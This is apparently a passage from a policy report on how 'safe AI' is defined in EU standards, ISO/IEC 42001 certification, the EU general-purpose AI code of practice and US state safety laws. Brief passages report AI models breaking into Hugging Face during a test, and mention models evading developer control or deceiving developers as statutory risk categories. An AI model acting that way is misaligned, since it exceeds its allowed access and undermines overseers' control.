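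Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made non-binding suggestions. The decision is good evidence that the Commission's supervision works as the law intends, but it does not settle whether vendors shaped the drafts, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct.

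### Faster drafting and a later law

JTC 21's first deadline was April 2025. The Commission's new request moved it to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The committee attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts new to standards work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. A standard that passed the first national vote could be published without a second. Multinationals gain less from filling a working group with colleagues when a small group does the drafting, but it matters more who sits in that small group. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) argues that the EU has robust ways to interfere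 in standard-setting but that using them may damage the legitimacy of European standards more broadly.

Vendors were meanwhile asking for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed a package that aimed to reduce administrative and compliance burdens on business (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These dates are 16 months and a year later than planned, respectively.

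The companies publicly asked for a delay and got most of it, so people subject to high-risk systems must wait longer for protection. But JTC 21 had missed its first deadline before the companies wrote their letter, and if the duties had applied without standards, vendors would have had to guess what "acceptable" meant. The missing standards are enough to explain the postponement, unless vendors held them up on purpose. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of doing so because those companies prefer to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced a document that shows this, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 could have lasted a year because of honest disagreement.

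By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any AI standard in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, still refers to organisations tasked with developing the standards. Vendors cannot yet use a harmonised standard to claim the presumption of conformity for a high-risk system.

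If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission bypass the committee and adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning any, preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Guidance is quicker but does not carry the presumption.

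Two critics, Birmingham professor Karen Yeung and consultant Patricia Shaw, would use common specifications routinely. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would keep work that mainly makes products compatible or sets minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over common specifications where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically contested. The hiring software belongs on the Commission's track, since the vendor gains from a loose limit on bias and the rejected applicants lose. A standard file format for its data belongs with the standards bodies. Many cases would be harder to sort, and Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria. Vendors would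 have a strong interest in those criteria, which would determine who drafts the rules for their products.

If the Commission wrote the specifications instead of JTC 21, vendors would still lobby, as they did over the cloud certificate. The Commission would also need far more technical staff than the dozen or so officials who reviewed the drafts in 2025, and it would probably have to ask companies for much of the information it lacked. But it would work under rules that do not bind JTC 21. It normally publishes draft implementing acts for comment, a committee of member states votes on them, and citizens can request its documents, including letters from companies. If a vendor asked for a looser definition of acceptable risk, an outsider would have a fair chance of finding the request and comparing it with the final text.

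## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and what they attest

The EU's standards are unfinished, but a vendor that wants outside confirmation of its trustworthiness can already buy a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that divided JTC 21. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023. The certifier confirms that an organisation runs a management system for AI, with written policies, named people in charge, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. The certifier does not confirm that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way to manage AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

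For example, hiring software might wrongly reject 2% more applicants from one ethnic group. A product certifier would run the software on test applications and compare the gap with a fixed limit, whereas a process auditor checks whether the vendor has a procedure for choosing a limit, testing against it and acting on the result.

### One certification from start to finish

The vendor first writes a scope statement listing the activities its management system covers. The standard, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), lets the vendor choose these activities itself. It could, for example, include its hiring software and leave out its customer-service chatbot. According to ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), a certifier's handbook for clients, the certifier must then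 check that the vendor's risk assessment covers everything in the scope, and must establish whether the vendor provides, develops or uses AI.

Next the vendor sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It might, for example, accept a gap of up to 3% in rejection rates between ethnic groups. It also has to assess what its software could do to individuals and society, including when customers misuse it in foreseeable ways. A vendor that had never compared rejection rates by ethnic group would find it hard to complete this assessment honestly.

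The vendor then chooses its controls, the measures that keep risks in check. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, such as a channel for staff to report concerns, records of where training data came from, and event logs. None is compulsory for everyone. The vendor compares its choices with the list and writes a statement of applicability justifying each control it includes or leaves out. The controls it adopts also leave the details to the vendor. The one on testing requires it to "define and document verification and validation measures", but the vendor still sets the 3% limit itself.

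In the first stage of the outside audit, auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. In this example, they would look for evidence that a competent person ran the bias test, that the gap was 2%, and that the responsible managers accepted the remaining risk. They would find all of this in order, but the rejected applicants would be no better off. If the vendor had skipped the test or ignored a result of 4%, the auditors should record a nonconformity, which the vendor must correct.

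The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a full audit for renewal. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot ended with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. A clean result means the auditors found no departure from the standard or the company's own rules in what they sampled, but it does not indicate how often Copilot gives a wrong answer.

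### Who wrote the standard

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the IEC share, drafted ISO/IEC 42001. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. Wael William Diab, a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, has chaired the subcommittee since it began in 2017, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). Futurewei is the US research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. ANSI, the US member of ISO, runs the subcommittee's secretariat.

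Many of the experts come from vendors. INCITS's *AI*, the site of the committee that prepares the US position, lists officers from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including Amazon, Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, as well as five federal agencies, two universities and one non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk. The British committee is more mixed. In *Helping AI grow with standards*, a manager at BSI, the British standards institution, told Cooper that the committee has around 150 experts, including Microsoft and Amazon staff, civil servants and people from more than 40 small firms. Seventeen of them sat in the working group that wrote the text, with more than 80 experts from other countries.

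Sources differ on who edited ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory named a Microsoft employee, whereas RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski* identifies the editor as a scientist who had advised Canadian companies, universities and public bodies on behalf of Canada's standards council. Both could be right, since a project may have several editors or change them. Either way, an editor has to write what the group agrees on.

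Vendors have been open about their part in developing ISO/IEC 42001. When Oracle advertised its own certificate in May 2026, it said the standard was developed with the company's "active participation". Vendor participation is ordinary in a standards body, and ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) points out that many SC 42 countries mainly use AI that others build. But *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that the national standards institutes mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI. They have to get it from the experts they send.

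### Who certifies the vendor, and who checks the certifier

As with other certificates, the vendor picks and pays the certifier. Amazon chose Schellman and Microsoft chose Mastermind. The United States, unlike each EU country, has more than one accreditation body, so ANAB accredits Schellman and IAS accredits Mastermind. ANAB belongs to ANSI, which also runs SC 42's secretariat and sells copies of the standard. BSI similarly represents Britain in the drafting, sells the standard and certifies companies against it. BSI (2025) promotes certification as a sign that a company follows "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use", but a certificate for a management system cannot support that claim.

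A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets rules for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for auditing management systems because, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifying AI management was a new market and its auditors needed specific competence criteria. An auditor trained on factory quality manuals, for example, may not notice that a bias test used the wrong comparison group. Amazon, Google and Microsoft obtained their first certificates before the standard was published in July 2025.

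The rules can also form part of a scheme for certifying AI products, but SC 42 has only begun that separate work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) backed a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, and the group is now working on schemes for AI systems themselves.

### What certified companies tell their customers

Amazon gives the most exact description of what its certificate covers. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that the certificate covers "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services" and that customers do not become certified by using those services. AWS's first certificate named four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and tools for answering business questions, reading documents and transcribing speech.

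In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) told customers that the certificate gives them further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". The standard sets no level of quality or safety that a service must meet. Google Cloud's own compliance text, *ISO/IEC 42001*, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

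Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that the models on its Azure platform, including OpenAI's, "prioritize responsible innovation and are validated by an independent third party". This wording suggests that somebody tested the models, but for Copilot, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that the auditor validated the company's framework and capabilities for managing risk. It adds that customers who need certification must hire an assessor for their own use of the product. Salesforce made the strongest claim, that its certificate shows it manages AI "responsibly, safely, and in compliance with laws and ethical expectations". It also called the certificate an accreditation, a term for the recognition given to certifiers.

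The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists Anthropic in its public register. The entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives a date and a general description of ISO/IEC 42001 but no scope statement, so a reader cannot tell which of Anthropic's activities the certificate covers.

Vendors' marketing departments overstate what the certificates attest, while their compliance departments describe it correctly. Certifiers can object to such overstatement: Ernst & Young CertifyPoint (2026) issued Google's certificate for a separate quality management standard on the condition that any promotion "must adhere to the scope and nature of certification". Customers cannot easily check the claims themselves, because ISO charges for its standards. *Regulatory Markets* reports a cost of about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022.

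### Why the EU drafted its own

The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management duty because of how the standard defines risk. A note in the standard does allow an organisation to adopt the definition used in product safety, which concerns harm and is close to the Act's. But this is optional, and a company that instead weighs harm to applicants against its own gains can still be certified.

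Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation identifies what customers, regulators and others require of it, including by law, and then decides which of those requirements its AI management system will address. The EU AI Act does not let a provider choose. It requires a strategy for complying with the law, tests before, during and after development, monitoring once the product is on sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. SC 42 could hardly have written these duties into its standard. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the guidelines for ISO and IEC standards forbid them to address legal compliance, because doing so could create barriers to trade. JTC 21 therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, around the Act's list of duties, and it went out for public comment in October 2025.

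The European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and Slovenia's institute published the European version in May 2026 (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026). That version gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it. But a vendor can now truthfully advertise a certificate for "the European standard on AI management", and many buyers will take that to mean compliance with the Act.

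### Who already accepts the certificate

Private buyers seem to be ahead of governments in asking for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* attributes growing demand partly to new regulation and partly to the AI update to Microsoft's supplier programme. Microsoft took part in drafting the standard, is certified under it, and adds to demand for it as a large customer. Its influence makes the certificate more common but doesn't change what the certificate means.

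Colorado's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that refers to ISO/IEC 42001. As passed in 2024, it required companies that use high-risk AI to run a reasonable risk-management programme, and it named the standard as one benchmark, along with a framework from the US standards agency NIST. Legislators have since reopened the law. Even the 2024 text referred to the standard and not the certificate, so a certificate would have been good evidence of compliance but would not have guaranteed it.

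### Do such certificates change what companies do?

Nobody has yet measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems better. The nearest evidence concerns ISO 14001, a similarly structured standard for environmental management. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major polluters, and found that the certified plants cut their emissions more. Cleaner companies may be more likely to seek certificates, but the difference remained when they tried to correct for this using each plant's earlier emissions and compliance record.

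Results for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, are weaker on safety. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters survived longer and grew faster. Their workers' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

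## Safe AI in the EU code of practice for general-purpose models

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, but for the most powerful models the EU also wants evidence about the models themselves. The AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice spells out which risks count and what an adequate assessment involves. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, and the companies it was meant for commented on every draft. Its safety chapter is the closest thing the EU has to an official definition of "safe" for these models.

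### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law and, with some exceptions for open-source models, must document the model. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

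The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The main legal argument for a shorter list of risks later relied on the word "specific".

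The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to danger, and the threshold quickly becomes outdated. The chairs wrote in a statement accompanying the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or make exceptions easier to obtain. Industry had also lobbied for a higher threshold during negotiations on the Act, so independent experts can want the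 same loosening as vendors for their own reasons.

Lawmakers left the details to a code partly because they were short of time. They added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could be ready. Under Article 56, a code would spell out the duties, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Corporate Europe Observatory blames the companies, arguing that they had already weakened the binding rules by the time of a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, which left important protections to a voluntary text.

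Providers that sign the code can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. Non-signatories have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, "including absence of financial interests", among the reasons they were selected.

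An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft, published in November 2024, drew 354, and the second, published that December, drew 336. A third draft followed in March 2025. The law called for a final text by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

News reports mention about 1,000 participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports more precisely that more than 1,000 applied and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission credited one such workshop in its announcement, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

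The table follows two passages through the drafts.

| Text | Risks that every provider must assess | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six proposed, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing, for example by the AI Office |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination still included; new optional tier | Required, with an exemption for models similar to existing ones |
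| Third draft, March 2025 | Four; discrimination now optional | Required from November 2025, with exemptions |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four; providers must also consider a list of others | Required, with exemptions |

### From six risks to four

The law firm DLA Piper lists the original six risks in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted the last category broadened (CDT, 2024). It argued that the term "large-scale" could mean that discrimination against small minorities gets lower priority, and that the draft should not cover only "illegal" discrimination because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI.

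The chairs moved in the opposite direction in the third draft. Providers always had to assess cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which now included automated AI research. The draft put discrimination alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democracy under "other types of risks for potential consideration". Providers had to assess one of these risks only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

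Suppose the hiring software that wrongly rejects 2% more applicants from one ethnic group runs on a large general-purpose model, and that the model causes the gap. A much weaker model might well produce the same gap, so under the third draft the model's provider could have concluded that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and ignored it.

In notes to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They called some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as EU data-protection law, dealt with them better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that this reading was too narrow, because the Act's recital on systemic risk names harmful bias, discrimination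 and harm to privacy. A recital guides the reading of a law but creates no duty by itself, so each side had some support in the legal text.

The chairs' second argument has weakened since the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Until those duties apply to hiring software in December 2027, job applicants have to rely on older data-protection and discrimination law.

The final text kept the four mandatory risks but restored part of what the third draft had taken out. A provider must now compile a list of possible systemic risks, drawing on named examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The chairs also added that a provider should look for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider in the example would have to consider discrimination,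 but could decide it was not a systemic risk.

### The duty to use outside assessors

The first draft's testing duty was broad but vague. It called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

By March 2025 the duty was much more precise, requiring independent assessors to examine each systemic risk the provider had identified. Many participants had complained that there were too few competent assessors, so the chairs delayed the duty until November 2025. They also exempted any model derived from one already on the market or similarly safe to it.

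The final text has no such delay. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider must give evaluators adequate computing power, information and time, and the guideline for time is at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, it must also give them a version of the model with the fewest safety measures, because refusals of dangerous requests may hide what the model can do. Two other changes favoured providers. The third draft called for outsiders to assess the risks as a whole, including through tests, while the final text calls for them only to test the model. The final text also dropped the AI Office's proposed role of recognising assessors.

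One of the two exemptions is for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one, with no higher benchmark scores and no new way of causing serious harm. A company can use this exemption for a cheaper version of its current model, but generally not for its most capable model so far. This seems a sensible way to direct scarce evaluators to the models that need them.

The other exemption is for a provider that looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is easier to abuse, since the provider both sets the terms it offers evaluators, who may refuse them, and judges the risk afterwards.

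After release, providers must also give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safety measures, unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one. Providers may not retaliate against these evaluators and generally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The shorter risk list also reduces outside testing. In a joint letter on the third draft, published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that assessors would examine only the risks the provider itself had identified. If the provider in the hiring example leaves out discrimination, the code does not require outside testing for it.

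### The "privileged access" investigation

On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation. Corporate Europe Observatory's report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with insiders, confidential lobbying papers and a reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops.

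Fifteen US companies were on that list, nearly half of it. Other participants attended working groups and large online plenaries, where they could not speak or use a chat and had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. Insiders told the researchers that organisers sometimes avoided controversial questions even when they were among the most popular, and that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

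The lobbying papers are stronger evidence than the interviews. In its confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft used identical words in papers to national governments to argue that large-scale, illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. They must have coordinated or copied a common source, such as a trade association's text.

The researchers also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process and summarise comments. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)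 reports that the Commission had not replied by the time of publication and that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true of the plenaries, where hundreds of organisations took part alongside a few dozen companies, but it overlooks the separate workshops. There was good reason to hold those workshops, because few people outside the companies know how they test their most advanced models, but that does not explain why the other participants could not read the minutes.

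Complaints about access continued. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025).

Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. The early drafts would have required companies to carry out "due diligence" on the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof. The third draft only required companies to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Authors often cannot find out whether a company trained a model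 on their books, so the due diligence requirement would have helped them more. The final code still has five copyright measures, according to EPRS (2025), including one on respecting owners' reservations of rights when collecting material from the web.

### Did the companies weaken the definition?

The evidence that the code was diluted is strong for its list of risks. The drafts are public, so anyone can compare their wording. Google and Microsoft asked in writing for a change that appeared in the third draft. The change spared providers a mandatory assessment and removed a safeguard for people exposed to biased models.

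The cause is harder to establish. The researchers' papers went to governments, and nothing published shows that the chairs read them, although both companies were on the list for the provider workshops. The chairs had no financial interest in the outcome, and their legal argument does not depend on the lobbying. Bengio had also warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for years, so a short list of extreme dangers may have matched some drafters' views. But the same chairs, working from the same legal definition, had included discrimination in their first two drafts. By March they had also received two rounds of feedback, which the companies had better opportunities than anyone else to give. The lobbying therefore probably caused part of the change.

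This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture than the cloud certificate or the sovereignty tender did, but one part of the proof is still disputed. On the chairs' reading of "specific", the change corrected an earlier legal mistake, while on CDT's reading it was weak capture, which the final text partly repaired. Strong capture is implausible because the public is better off with the code than without it.

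The code did, however, keep the duty to use outside assessors. A non-profit representative told the investigators that technology companies had resisted outside evaluation, though much less than the copyright rules. The companies gained exemptions and a narrower task for the evaluators. The code also kept the requirements to set measurable risk levels for the four mandatory risks and to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. Each provider still sets its own levels, which it must justify in a safety framework of the kind that several developers already published voluntarily. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which receives relatively little attention in the Act itself.

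Because the code is voluntary, the companies had bargaining power that they do not have over a law. An anonymous civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to win them over. Meta's chief lobbyist had warned that the company would not sign without significant changes.

### Who signed

The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code that August (EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral had signed. Two of these signatories had argued against the second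 draft.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had used much the same argument in their lobbying papers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. This fits the investigators' finding that the companies minded the copyright rules more than the safety tests.

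Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act, so it has to convince the AI Office by other means that it complies. It refused even after the drafters had met several of the industry's demands, which shows that softening a voluntary text does not always win signatures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

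The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to have addressed the same matters in another way. The code has therefore become a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel, which the chairs had recommended.

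The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. With so few staff, the Office will depend heavily on what providers and their chosen evaluators report.

An incident in July 2026 suggested that the chairs had been right to keep cyberattacks and loss of control on the mandatory list. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own during a test. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026).

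The public will also struggle to see how providers use their discretion under the code. The second draft required them to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. The chairs weakened this in the third draft to match the AI Act more closely, and the final text asks only for summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A provider may decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, or report that it could not find an outside evaluator. The AI Office can ask for the reasons, but job applicants rejected by hiring software that uses the model may never learn of the decision.

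## Safe AI in US state laws and federal purchasing

Under the EU code, each provider sets its own risk levels in a safety framework. Three US states now require safety frameworks too, which AI companies first wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework. A typical framework names a few severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. It describes the test results that would mark a model as dangerous and the safeguards the company would add before releasing it.

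No law required these documents until California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators openly modeled the requirement on what companies already did. The findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), describe such frameworks as an existing "industry best practice". Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that the company and its rivals already followed. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this route from company practice to law in early 2024.

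### The same severe harm, different deadlines

The three laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words, as a comparison of SB 53 with the final text of RAISE from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

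- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

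| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE (final) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

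The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. A developer must report the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or a loss of control over the model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. San Francisco Public Press (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in concluding that the laws merely document disasters, but serious incidents can still go unreported when nobody is hurt. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so under the wording of all three laws, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the state only if the models had also deceived OpenAI itself.

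### Who decides what is dangerous

Each law requires a large developer to publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. No legislature set a threshold or a minimum safeguard. The chair of the California committee that examined the bill said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols".

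Suppose a developer's framework counts a model as dangerous once it can guide a novice through 80% of the steps for making a pathogen, and the developer's next model reaches 85%. If the developer releases that model without the promised safeguards, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. But the developer can first raise its threshold to 90%, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek fines for broken promises and misleading statements, but not for weak thresholds. The fines also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

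Anthropic dropped such a promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. It removed that commitment, reasoning that a pause by one careful developer could leave the lead to less careful ones. SB 53 had then been in force for less than two months. The commitment was in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, but the law would have allowed the same change to that framework. Five months earlier, Anthropic had argued for SB 53, saying that competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

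In Illinois, an outside auditor checks the same promises, reporting whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, which include following its own. The auditor does not have to judge whether a 90% threshold was sensible. The developer picks and pays the auditor, subject to some limits on conflicts of interest. California has no audit, and enforcement there relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

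### The case for this design

Developers run the tests and see their models months before anyone else, so they usually know the risks best. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI told Illinois legislators that model capabilities double every four months. At that pace, a test written into a statute could be useless before the statute took effect. Anthropic accordingly praised SB 53 for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". Published frameworks also let researchers and journalists compare companies and criticise the weak ones.

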